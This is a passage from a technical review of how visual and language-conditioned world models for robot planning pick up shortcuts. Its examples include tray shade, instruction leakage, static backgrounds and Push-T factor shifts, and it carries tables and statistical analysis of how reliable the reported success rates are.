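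Even a matching goal picture may not be enough when shade interacts with position. Suppose the task also requires the correct angle, and the encoder halves all distances, but not angles, when the tray is dark. Plan A ends 2 cm from the goal at the correct angle, and plan B ends at the goal with an angle error of 1.5 latent units.

| Tray in both images | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Plan chosen |
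|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 2² = 4 | 1.5² = 2.25 | B |
| Dark | (0.5 × 2)² = 1 | 1.5² = 2.25 | A |

The tray's shade now determines the plan, even though the model predicts both physical outcomes correctly. The original shortcut is also an interaction, between shade and push, because the shade changes the predicted movement per unit of push and so has a larger effect on large pushes. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) describes the same limit for paired simulator rollouts, where subtracting one latent future from the other exactly removes an additive background effect but not a background effect that interacts with the state.

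The cancellation also depends on the cost formula. Alrasheed and colleagues score plans by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two latent states. Suppose the goal is at 10 cm, two plans end at 6 and 15 cm, and the shade is the same in both images. The plan that ends at 6 cm has the smaller squared distance however the shade is encoded. The plan with the smaller cosine distance is the one that ends at 15 cm if the shade is encoded as 10, and the one that ends at 6 cm if it is encoded as 30.

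Min and colleagues also measured how much shared errors matter in trained models. They compared 300 candidate plans from each starting point, across four kinds of model and four tasks. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, most of the error was common to all candidates. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between candidates improved their ranking more than correcting the common error did. But in a separate study of LeWM that executed the selected actions, correcting the common error worked better on Push-T and on one version of Reacher. The size of a shared error therefore doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

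### Which score reveals which dependence

A third score is the action the robot chooses. The experimenter keeps the block and the goal fixed, swaps the tray, and compares the first push. The tray-reading robot pushes with 20 units on a dark tray, 13.3 on a grey one and 10 on a pale one, whichever block is there. This exposes the shortcut even for the heavy block on the pale tray, which eventually reaches the goal. Because the cross-entropy method samples at random, the experimenter should also plan several times from the same image to see how much the push varies when the tray stays the same.

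The table compares the three scores. Prediction error here is the difference between the latent movement predicted for a fixed push and the movement obtained by encoding the next image.

| How the model uses the tray | Success with replanning | Prediction error | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor infers weight from it, grey tray | Unchanged | Rises | Changes |
| Predictor infers weight from it, trays reversed | Falls for light blocks only | Rises for both blocks | Changes |
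| Latent state stores the shade separately | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Encoder misplaces the block by 2 cm, goal picture on another tray | Falls | Unchanged | Changes |

Prediction error doesn't reveal the encoder's mistake in the last row because the same 2 cm shift affects the images before and after the push. Comparing the encoded position with the block's true position would reveal it. The first push changes in every row where the tray affects the robot's behaviour, but the experimenter also needs the prediction error to tell whether the encoder or the predictor is responsible.

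## Withholding or falsifying the instruction given to a tabletop world model

In the constructed example, the tray's colour was part of the camera image, so an experimenter would have to edit pixels to change it. Some world models also take a written instruction, which can be deleted or replaced without changing the image. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, used this test on a model that seemed to represent the positions of objects relative to each other. The model was copying the answer from the instruction, a fault they call instruction leakage.

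### The task and the model

Each scene shows four coloured shapes on a board. One shape is the target and another is the reference. The target lies to the left of, to the right of, above or below the reference, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. A push moves the target by a deterministic rule. The experimenters can add ambiguity, on a scale from 0 to 4, by giving several objects the same colour and shape.

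The instruction always follows one template, such as "move the red square to the left of the blue circle". It names the relation that the test later scores, and in the training data that relation is correlated with the one in the current scene. A program given only the instruction could therefore score well.

The model, PrismWM, belongs to the same family as LeWM. Besides a latent state z, its encoder produces position anchors p, which are explicit coordinates for the objects that matter. In the first version, called GoalDyn, the predictor also receives the instruction ℓ:

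(z′, p′) = P(z, p, a, ℓ)

To score the model, Wang, Wei and Ling compare the coordinates of the two anchors. If the anchors differ more horizontally than vertically, the relation is left or right. Otherwise, it is above or below. They do this both for the anchors that the encoder finds in the current image and for those that the predictor forecasts after one push. The encoder never receives the instruction, so only the forecast anchors can leak it.

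### Removing the instruction, then replacing it

With the instruction present, GoalDyn's forecast anchors gave the right relation in about 90 percent of episodes, and accuracy was almost the same at ambiguity levels 0, 2 and 4. This could mean that the model is robust to ambiguity, but it could also mean that the model copies the relation from the instruction, because duplicate shapes make the scene harder to interpret without making the instruction any harder.

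In the goal-withheld test, Wang, Wei and Ling replaced the instruction with zeros and kept the images and actions the same. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.27, averaged over three training runs at ambiguity level 2. GoalDyn had always received an instruction in training, so the zeros might simply have disrupted the predictor, which is the usual weakness of cue removal.

The counterfactual-goal test addresses that objection with a cue swap, giving the model a normal sentence that names the wrong relation. The forecast anchors matched the false instruction in 94.5 percent of 256 cases and the true scene in 2.3 percent. As on a reversed-correlation split, accuracy this far below chance points to a shortcut rather than a disrupted model. Both figures come from a single training run, but the gap between them is much too large for sampling error to explain.

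The source of the images also affected the scores. When Wang, Wei and Ling tried a quick version of their readout on freshly generated scenes, a model with a well-trained encoder scored 0.35, compared with 0.84 on frames from the training data set. The encoder was sensitive to differences in rendering, and the lower score could easily be mistaken for leakage in a model that was processing the scene correctly. They therefore ran the goal-withheld test on frames from the training set. They used fresh scenes only for the counterfactual test, reasoning that copying from the sentence does not depend on how the picture looks.

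With that precaution, the case meets all five validity conditions for classifier tests, and more easily than most image experiments do. The cue is a separate input, so there is no need to guess which pixels carry it or check for traces left by editing. The template guarantees that the cue was correlated with the answer in training. Changing the sentence can't move a block, so the correct forecast for a given push stays the same. The false instruction is the same kind of sentence the model was trained on. The program that draws each scene stores the position of every shape, which supplies the correct answer.

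### The comparison with language inference

Wang, Wei and Ling compare leakage to a known problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a widely used data set, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for always giving the most common label. It also beat this baseline on five of the nine other data sets.

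The hypotheses revealed the label because of how people had written them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" indicated a contradiction. An easy way to contradict a caption about someone's activity is to write that the person is asleep.

However, a hypothesis-only baseline, like the background-only classifiers of Xiao and colleagues, shows only that a model could ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model trained on both sentences did ignore the context. They rewrote the context in 600 examples so that the correct label changed, but kept the sentence that hinted at the original label. The model mostly used the context despite these hints, giving the new label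 in 75 to 90 percent of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change and in 42 percent for the eighth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and reports that whether models use the context depends on the task and the data.

The counterfactual-goal test is closer to Srikanth and Rudinger's experiment than to the hypothesis-only baseline, because it examines a trained model that has all its inputs. Their language model mostly overrode the giveaway, but GoalDyn almost never did.

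### When a model copies the instruction

Wang, Wei and Ling propose that leakage occurs when the instruction names the quantity being scored, and that it hardly depends on how informative the other inputs are. They tested this rule in two environments that other researchers had built.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple grid world with instructions such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". The relation scored here was left or right. A model with the instruction in its predictor scored 1.00 when the instruction was true. When the instruction was false, the model's answer always matched it instead of the scene. A model given only the scene scored 0.86, so the relation was not hard to see. The experiment is a little less independent of the experimenters than it sounds, because they presumably added the location phrases themselves.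 The standard instructions in the GoToLocal level they used don't need such phrases.

Language-Table, a contrasting case, comes from *Interactive Language* (2022), a project on steering robots with live instructions. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes the Language-Table set-up as a robot arm that pushes eight plastic blocks around a table. An instruction such as "push the blue cube towards the red moon" names two blocks but not the direction of travel, which depends on where the blocks are. Wang, Wei and Ling measured leakage here with a cosine, which is near 1 if the predicted movement follows a false instruction and near 0 if it does not. A model they deliberately built to leak scored 0.97, so the measure can detect leakage. The Language-Table model scored about 0, rising to 0.17 when they added a word giving the direction to each instruction.

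That last comparison supports the rule most directly, because only the wording changed. However, the effect is small, and the score is noisy because the blocks move so little in each step.

The predictor may rely on the instruction only when the action provides too little information. To test this, Wang, Wei and Ling scaled the action input to half and then to zero.

| Setting | Full action | Half | None |
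|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, instruction names the relation | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Language-Table, instruction names only the blocks | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Language-Table, direction added | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.032 |

Leakage does not grow from left to right, although it should if the sentence and the action competed. But the tabletop score starts so close to its maximum that it could hardly grow, and in the second row there is no answer to copy. Only the third row could have shown a clear increase, and that row is noisy. The table shows that a fully informative action does not prevent leakage, but it is weaker evidence that the action makes no difference at all.

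### When a forecast should depend on language

A forecast that changes with the text is a fault only if the text has no bearing on what happens next, as when the push is fixed. In other designs, the text describes the action itself. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turns numerical commands into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and a predictor that ignored those would be useless. *EA-WM* (2026) describes a swap that resembles the counterfactual-goal test but has the opposite pass criterion. The experimenters kept the first frame of a hammering task, replaced both the text and the planned motion with those of a bottle task, and counted it as a success that the predicted robot moved differently.

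*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge because its predictor receives the instruction but no action. It forecasts what the scene will look like if the robot follows the instruction. That forecast should change with the instruction, so swapping instructions cannot by itself show whether the predictor is forecasting the scene or copying the instruction.

Wang, Wei and Ling classed published designs as exposed or immune according to whether language reaches the predictor, but their own rule suggests a finer division. They list *ThinkJEPA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) as exposed, but its language model receives a general request to summarise the video, which doesn't name an outcome to copy. They list the model in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) as immune, but it receives a description of the goal when it generates its sequence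 of actions and states, so it seems worth testing. Wang, Wei and Ling had found no model with public weights and language in its predictor, so they demonstrated leakage only in models they had trained themselves.

### Keeping the goal out of the predictor

The repair is to remove the instruction from the predictor, which becomes

(z′, p′) = P(z, p, a)

The instruction then enters only the planner's cost, which measures how well the forecast anchors satisfy the requested relation. This design is called goal-free dynamics. The repaired version, GoalFree, also learns from the true positions of the objects in the current image, whereas GoalDyn's training corrected only the forecast positions. The table compares four versions at ambiguity level 2. The accuracies come from one training run, and the control results are averages over three.

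| Version | Accuracy from current image | Forecast, instruction given | Forecast, instruction withheld | Control success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoalDyn | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| GoalDyn, also trained on current positions | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| NoGoal, no instruction in the predictor | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| GoalFree | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

Over three runs, GoalFree averaged 0.88 accuracy with or without the instruction. The two scores have to be equal because its predictor doesn't take the instruction as input, but the high accuracy means the model gets the relation from the image. Better vision isn't enough, since the model in the second row has an encoder that captures the scene well, but its predictor still loses a third of its accuracy without the instruction. NoGoal's two forecast scores should be equal but differ by 0.05, so gaps of that size are weak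 evidence of a real effect.

Other designs also keep language out of the predictor. *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation* (Chahe and Zhou, 2026) uses the instruction only to suggest initial actions to the planner. *JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) blocks the instruction from the predictor and tests the block by switching instructions. The switch changed the actions the policy chose, but with observations and actions held fixed, the forecasts were identical. As with GoalFree, the design guarantees this result, so the test confirms that the block works as built.

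To test robot control, Wang, Wei and Ling started each trial in a scene where the requested relation did not yet hold, and the robot replanned after every push. The instruction therefore didn't match the scene, whereas in training it did. When GoalDyn received the instruction while simulating its plans, it succeeded in only 3 percent of trials, no better than random pushes. It probably failed because it predicted the requested relation after every push, which left the planner with little basis for choosing one push over another. The 0.14 in the table is GoalDyn's result when only the planner's cost function used the instruction.

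*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite fault, in which robot policies keep performing a familiar task regardless of the instruction.

Removing the leak stopped the readout from depending on the instruction and undid the harm to planning. But GoalFree still did no better at control than NoGoal, which left the instruction out from the start and read the relation far less accurately. Much better control was possible, since a planner with the true physics succeeded in 71 percent of trials. Wang, Wei and Ling blame the predictor, which learned from single steps, drifts over longer sequences and underestimates how far objects move.

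The repaired model did not learn a general sense of left and right either. At ambiguity level 4, GoalFree's accuracy on the current image was 0.32, close to guessing. Results were worse when the level changed between training and testing. A model trained at level 2 identified the relation correctly in 86 percent of scenes at that level but in only 26 to 33 percent at every other level, including level 0, which has no duplicates to make the relation ambiguous. Wang, Wei and Ling suspect that the anchors rely on cues specific to the training scenes. The goal tests could not have found this, because those cues are in the image and nobody has yet identified them.

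## Changing the background behind a visual planner

Unlike a written instruction, the background is part of the image and usually takes up most of it. It can harm a planner during training, if the model learns to encode the background at the expense of the objects, or at test time, if the background is unlike any in the training data. Both problems lower the success rate, but only the second requires changing the background to detect it.

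### Why predictive training favours whatever stays still

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrates the training problem with videos of a single dot moving around a square. Each video has 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and the action at each step is the dot's displacement. Sobal and colleagues trained JEPAs on a million such videos, froze the models, and trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the predicted latent states.

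The background behind the dot was noise, either random pixels or small photographs. The noise changed with every frame in the changing condition, and only between videos in the fixed condition. A single frame looks the same in both conditions, so any difference in the results must come from how the noise changes over time.

With changing noise, the JEPAs located the dot at least as well as a model trained to reconstruct the image. With fixed noise, they failed even after a search over 100 settings for each type and level of noise. The reconstruction model still found the dot, at least until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

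A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder ignores the dot and copies some of the noise values, s, into the latent state. The noise doesn't change within a video, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged is always right:

‖P(s, a) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² = ‖s − s‖² = 0

The safeguard against collapse doesn't help, because s differs from one video to the next and its values are independent of each other. The total loss is zero even though the latent state contains nothing about the dot.

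As Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, point out, this proves that a useless encoder can reach zero loss, not that training prefers it. The dot is predictable too, since the predictor receives the action. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give a fuller account. The safeguard fixes how much information the latent state holds, and among the sets of features that fit, an ideally trained model keeps the set S whose current values are most informative about its own next values:

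maximise I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A fixed background in one frame perfectly predicts the background in the next, and a detailed one can take up the entire latent state. If the background changes at random every frame, it carries no information about the next frame, so the latent state encodes the dot instead.

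How slowly a feature changes is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model keeps it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, which changes unpredictably but helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. In their experiments, an unpredictable feature became easier to decode the more it helped predict other features. A cue can likewise get into the latent state by helping to predict other features.

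Sobal and colleagues also made videos with three dots, one moved by the action, one moving at random and one stationary. The table gives the probe's error for each dot, where the side of the square is 1.

| Training method | Dot moved by the action | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, VICReg safeguard | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA, SimCLR safeguard | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
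| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The first JEPA represents the controlled dot worse than a network with random weights does, so training made that information harder to recover. Inverse dynamics, in which an extra network predicts the action from two consecutive latent states, captures what the action moves but loses what stands still, which for a robot might be an obstacle.

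The SimCLR version learns to distinguish the correct next frame from frames of other videos, and it can do this using only a background that stays fixed within each video. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, call this a "predictive shortcut". They removed it by taking the incorrect frames from the same video, where the background is identical and can't identify the correct frame. Errors then stayed close to those of a supervised model for the dot and for footage of a real pendulum. Noise that drifts over about the length of a video remained a problem.

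### The same fault in current planners

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects planning. They replaced the plain backgrounds of four simulated tasks with wood grain, using a different piece of the texture for each recording and keeping it still throughout. LeWM, trained on these images, succeeded in 4.0 percent of Push-T runs. Adding inverse dynamics raised that to 83.6 percent. MotionJEPA must also predict an encoding of the pixel difference between consecutive frames, which cancels out a still background. It reached 78.4 percent. Across the four tasks, the average was 20.4 percent for LeWM, 77.2 percent for LeWM with inverse dynamics and 81.8 percent for MotionJEPA.

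The training loss does not reveal when a model loses information about an object's position. In a side-scrolling game with a jumping dinosaur, a probe could predict the dinosaur's position quite well after 5,000 training steps, but by 20,000 steps it did no better than guessing the average position. The loss curve did not reflect this change.

Real recordings have this structure by default. In DROID, a large collection of robot videos, the scene, lighting and objects differ between episodes. Zhang and colleagues found that differences between episodes accounted for 75 percent of the variance in their model's latent states on DROID, compared with 28 percent on the simulated Cube task, where the scene hardly varies. They scored plans by how closely the gripper's planned path followed an expert's, with zero for an arm that doesn't move. Without inverse dynamics, the score was about zero. The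 latent states still varied in many independent directions, so the model would have passed a standard check for collapse.

This fault differs from the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described, because the model has lost track of the block rather than learned a false rule about how blocks move. It also fails on the kind of background it trained on, so an ordinary held-out test exposes the fault without reversing a correlation.

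### Distractors that a model can learn

Models that reconstruct images coped with Sobal and colleagues' fixed noise, but they fail on a different kind of background. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) studied learnable distractors, details that a model can predict perfectly but are useless for the task. They put 2,500 patterns of coloured squares behind a simulated running cheetah. The cheetah's previous action and the time elapsed determined which pattern appeared, so the background changed constantly but not randomly.

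DreamerV3's average score fell from 521 on the plain version of the task to 158. Its reconstructions showed the squares accurately but blurred the cheetah or left out parts of it. When the same patterns appeared in random order, DreamerV3 learned to run, so clutter alone does not explain the drop. Hutson and colleagues conclude that the model used its limited capacity on the part of the image it could learn to predict. The score of DrQv2, an agent without a world model, fell only from 736 to 565.

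Their remedy weights the reconstruction error by how strongly each object in the image influences the chosen action. It scored 383 with the learnable patterns and 712 without them. On a harder task, in which a one-legged robot must stand, only one of its three training runs succeeded, but none of the twelve runs of the four older world models did.

### DINO-WM on an unfamiliar background

The experiments so far put the troublesome background into the training data. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) instead trained DINO-WM on its usual images and changed only the background at test time, leaving the physics unaltered. They tested it on Push-T and on PointMaze, a task in which the planner steers a ball through a maze. The five shifts were a slight colour change, a colour gradient, a large colour change, a large colour gradient, and coloured dots that drift across the scene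 without touching anything.

Toso and colleagues attribute DINO-WM's failures to the bias towards slow features. That explanation doesn't fit well, because DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so the prediction loss can't change it. Another of their observations suggests that the problem comes from pretraining. They found that the direction of greatest variation in DINOv2's features mainly reflects background and layout. The predictor was then trained on features from only one background.

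Their proposed solution is a bisimulation encoder, a small trained network placed on top of the frozen one. Two states are bisimilar if they earn the same reward and lead to the same future. The bisimulation distance measures how far two states are from meeting that standard:

d(z, z′) = |r(z) − r(z′)| + γ W₁(next states from z, next states from z′)

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one distribution has to move to become the other. Toso and colleagues dropped the reward term, since DINO-WM trains without rewards. Their encoder turns the 384 numbers that DINOv2 produces for each image patch into 32. For two recorded states, w and w′ in the smaller space, training adds this penalty to the usual prediction error:

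(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖P(w, a) − P(w′, a′)‖)²

The distance between two states should thus match the discounted distance between their predicted successors. Suppose two images show the ball in the same place on different floors, and their latent states are a distance b apart. A push doesn't change the floor, so the successors are also b apart, and the penalty is (1 − γ)²b². The penalty is smallest when b is zero, that is, when the encoder ignores the floor.

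The same calculation applies to two balls on the same floor. If both receive the same push and stay b apart, the penalty is again (1 − γ)²b², and it pulls their latent states together. Without the reward term, complete collapse carries no penalty. Toso and colleagues recognised this risk and added a regulariser that keeps the latent states spread out, except along the direction of greatest variation, which they assume is mostly background. What gets discarded therefore depends heavily on that assumption. All the training images had the same background, so the penalty was never applied to the same ball position on two different floors.

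The robustness in their main results seems to depend on the pretrained features as well as the penalty. When they trained the visual encoder from scratch with the penalty, PointMaze success fell from 68 percent on the usual background to 26 percent after the large colour change.

The last model in the comparison is DINO-WM with domain randomisation, a standard technique that varies the appearance of the training images. Toso and colleagues gave 40 percent of the PointMaze data a random background, fixed within each trajectory and different between trajectories. The same arrangement ruined LeWM in the wood-grain experiment, but it helps here, presumably because a frozen encoder can't respond by ceasing to represent the ball. Domain randomisation, the usual remedy for background sensitivity, could therefore harm a model that learns its encoder from robot data.

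### Relative loss and absolute success

Toso and colleagues report how much of its original success each model loses:

relative loss = 1 − (success after the shift / success before it)

The table converts their figures back into success rates and keeps the mean relative loss in the last column, where a negative value is a gain. For Push-T, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. DINO-WM's success rate of 0.48 on the usual background is far below the 0.90 that Zhou and colleagues reported with 18,500 samples.

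| Task and model | No change | Slight colour change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM with randomisation | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 7.8% |
| PointMaze, bisimulation encoder | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | −3.1% |
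| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 47.6% |
| Push-T, bisimulation encoder | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 7.8% |

On Push-T, the ranking under the two mildest shifts depends on whether the measure is the relative drop in success or the success rate itself. DINO-WM loses 21 percent of its success and the bisimulation encoder loses none, but DINO-WM started from a higher rate and still succeeds slightly more often, in 38 percent of runs against 36. Under the three stronger shifts, the bisimulation encoder loses less and succeeds more often.

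A more extreme case comes from PointMaze, where Toso and colleagues also tested their method with another pretrained encoder, SimDINOv2. This version has a mean relative loss of only 3.0 percent, but it succeeds in 40 percent of runs on the usual background and about 39 percent on the shifted ones. Plain DINO-WM has a relative loss of 21.5 percent but still averages 63 percent success across the same shifts.

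The relative drop in success rate is the better measure of how much a background change affects a given model, but absolute success is more useful for choosing a model. A weak planner can look robust if the relative drop is reported without the original success rate.

### How much 50 runs can show

Each success rate in the table comes from 50 runs. If a planner's true success rate is p, the observed rate over n runs will fall within this margin about 95 percent of the time:

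margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 50, the margin is ±14 percentage points at p = 0.5 and ±11 points at p = 0.8. The difference between two models includes the error of both, so its margin is about ±20 points when both are near 50 percent.

DINO-WM's largest drops are well outside these margins. It falls by 32 points on PointMaze under the large gradient (margin 18) and by 34 points on Push-T after the large colour change (margin 17). The 8-point drop on PointMaze after the slight colour change could easily be chance, and the drop with the moving dots amounts to a single run out of 50.

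Many of the differences between models are less secure. The 12-point gap between the two Push-T models on the usual background has a margin of 19 points. Pooling the five shifts gives 250 runs per model and narrows the margins:

| Comparison across the five shifts | Successful runs out of 250 | Gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, bisimulation encoder v DINO-WM | 201 v 157 | 18 points | 8 points |
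| PointMaze, bisimulation encoder v randomisation | 201 v 189 | 5 points | 7 points |
| Push-T, bisimulation encoder v DINO-WM | 83 v 63 | 8 points | 8 points |

The new encoder clearly does better than plain DINO-WM on the shifted PointMaze backgrounds. The evidence that it beats randomisation is weak, even though its mean relative loss on PointMaze is −3.1 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for randomisation. That 3.1 percent gain is about one extra success per 50 runs, and there is no obvious reason why an unfamiliar background should improve control. The encoder's advantage on Push-T is borderline.

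Dividing one noisy success rate by another increases the uncertainty further. The bisimulation encoder's loss of 0.0 percent under the mild Push-T shifts has a margin of error of roughly 50 percentage points, because each of the two rates used to calculate it is based on 18 successes.

These margins cover only random variation in the starting positions and goals, and retraining each model would add more. The planner's settings also affect success rates. When Toso and colleagues planned 15 steps ahead instead of 5, the bisimulation encoder's success rate on the usual PointMaze background rose from 78 to 94 percent, a larger change than any of the five shifts caused in that model.

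Reducing the margin of error on a difference to 10 percentage points would take about 190 runs per condition. Experimenters could learn more from fewer runs by using the same starting positions and goals with both backgrounds and counting how often the outcome changes. Some runs are harder than others whatever the background, and pairing removes much of that variation.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar input?

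DINO-WM's largest losses are real, but they don't show that it learned a shortcut. Plain DINO-WM was trained on only one background, so the background couldn't be correlated with the right answer. The changed background is better described as an unfamiliar input.

The model may still depend on the background. Its predictor learned from features that always included the same floor, and nothing in training penalised it for relying on them. Hutson and colleagues similarly observe that when a policy is trained on a background that never changes, a small change to the background can strongly affect the action it chooses, because the model is "immediately out of domain". This dependence is a practical problem, but it does not involve a false rule that would give the errors a pattern.

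The PointMaze results fit this reading. DINO-WM's performance drops more under the large shifts than under the mild ones, as we would expect if the damage grows with distance from the training images. Training on randomised backgrounds removes the drop for the milder changes but leaves a 22 percent drop under the large gradient, which the training backgrounds didn't cover.

The frozen encoder may have learned shortcuts during pretraining. A new floor colour could trigger one of these shortcuts and also be unfamiliar to the predictor. Success rates can't distinguish these two effects, but a consistent error in the ball's encoded position on certain floors would be a reason to look for a shortcut.

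The same caution applies to unfamiliar changes in an object's colour, size or shape. To test for a shortcut in the predictor, an experimenter needs training data in which the background varies and correlates with some physical property, such as friction. The experimenter can later reverse this planted correlation using only backgrounds the model has already seen.

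## Varying colour, size and shape across several world models

In the *stable-worldmodel* study of May 2026, Maes and colleagues tested three world models on Push-T, changing one property of the scene at a time, such as the block's colour or the pusher's size. They call these properties factors of variation. The simulator holds each new value fixed for a whole run, so flicker between frames can't cause a failure.

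### Thirteen changes to Push-T

The start and goal of each run are 25 steps apart in the same recorded trajectory, and the robot has 50 steps to reach the goal. The planner executes all 25 steps of a plan before it observes the scene again, so replanning can mask an error only once. On a board 512 units wide, a run succeeds if the pusher and block end within 20 units of their goal positions and the block is within 20 degrees of its goal angle.

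The table gives success rates in percent. The marker is the leftover green T, which doesn't define the goal, so altering it doesn't change the correct plan.

| What changes | Physics altered? | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | No | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher colour | No | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | No | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Marker colour | No | 14 | 10 | 20 |
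| Marker size | No | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Marker angle | No | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Marker position | No | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Pusher angle | No | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Pusher size | Yes | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | Yes | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher shape | Yes | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | Yes | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Pusher's starting velocity | Starting state only | 16 | 16 | 14 |

A new background colour hurts LeWM and PLDM most, with success rates falling from 50.8 to 6 percent. PLDM's success rate does not fall when the pusher changes shape, although that change affects how the pusher contacts the block.

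For LeWM, moving the marker reduces success the least of the thirteen changes, although Maes and colleagues write that it drastically reduces success in every model. Moving the marker could also show whether a model predicts that the block will drift towards the green T, but the experimenter would have to check whether the block's predicted path bends towards the marker's new position.

### Why the starting scores are so low

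The same three models did far better in the study's main comparison, where LeWM succeeded in 94 percent of runs, PLDM in 78 and DINO-WM in 92. Those runs used starts and goals from expert demonstrations, the kind of data the models had trained on. According to an appendix caption, Maes and colleagues took the starts and goals for the factor tests from trajectories in which the pusher moved at random. Random movement presumably leaves the pusher and block in arrangements that experts seldom produce. The row labelled "nothing" therefore already contains a shift from the training data, and every other row adds a second one.

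The choice of baseline can make a result look like a loss or a gain. Three months earlier, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reported the same thirteen DINO-WM scores beside an unshifted score of 94 percent for expert goals. It also reported a score of 12 percent for random-policy goals. DINO-WM succeeds in 18 percent of runs with a recoloured block. This is a relative drop of 81 percent from the 94 percent score and 10 percent from the later baseline of 20 percent, but a relative gain of 50 percent over the 12 percent score.

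DINO-WM also starts at 20 percent and so has little room to fall, which means its small drops don't show that it is robust. The factor scores are all multiples of 2, which suggests 50 runs each. With 50 runs, a drop of less than about 14 points from DINO-WM's starting score could plausibly be due to chance. Only two of the thirteen changes, resizing the pusher and moving the marker, lowered its score by at least that much. After the background change, DINO-WM succeeds in 10 percent of runs and LeWM in 6 percent, which would be a difference of two runs.

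### A change that should do nothing

The pusher is round, so it looks and behaves the same at every angle. The table row that changes its angle can therefore serve as a control, though Maes and colleagues don't present it as one. In that row, LeWM scores 14 percent, compared with 50.8 percent without the change, and PLDM scores 22 percent. Unless the simulator draws a mark on the pusher that shows its orientation, something other than the angle must differ between this row and the unshifted one.

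An early version of the simulator's code, stable-worldmodel's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.envs.pusht*, suggests a possible explanation. When experimenters name a factor to vary, it replaces the default list of factors to randomise, so the pusher and block start from fixed positions unless the experimenters name those too. This change in starting positions could lower success in every row. That version also ignores three of the settings: the angle of a round pusher, the size of the marker and the size of a T-shaped block. If Maes and colleagues used it, these three rows are all controls, and LeWM's true baseline is their average of 20 percent. Against that baseline, changing the background would still lower LeWM's success, but changing the block's colour, at 22 percent, would not.

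The code may well have changed before the May experiments, and PLDM's 52 percent with a new pusher shape doesn't fit this explanation. The large drops for LeWM and PLDM are therefore uncertain evidence about any particular factor. Running the full procedure with a change that has no effect, as Xiao and colleagues did with their Mixed-Same images, would have taken 50 runs per model.

### Prediction error hardly separates success from failure

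Maes and colleagues also asked whether a model's prediction error shows which plans will fail. They recorded the error for 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift:

1. expert trajectories from the training set
2. expert trajectories held out from training
3. random-policy trajectories
4. random-policy trajectories with all the factors varied together

For both LeWM and PLDM, the errors grew from the first level to the last. Within each level, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error did not mean a plan would work, and many plans with a high error did work.

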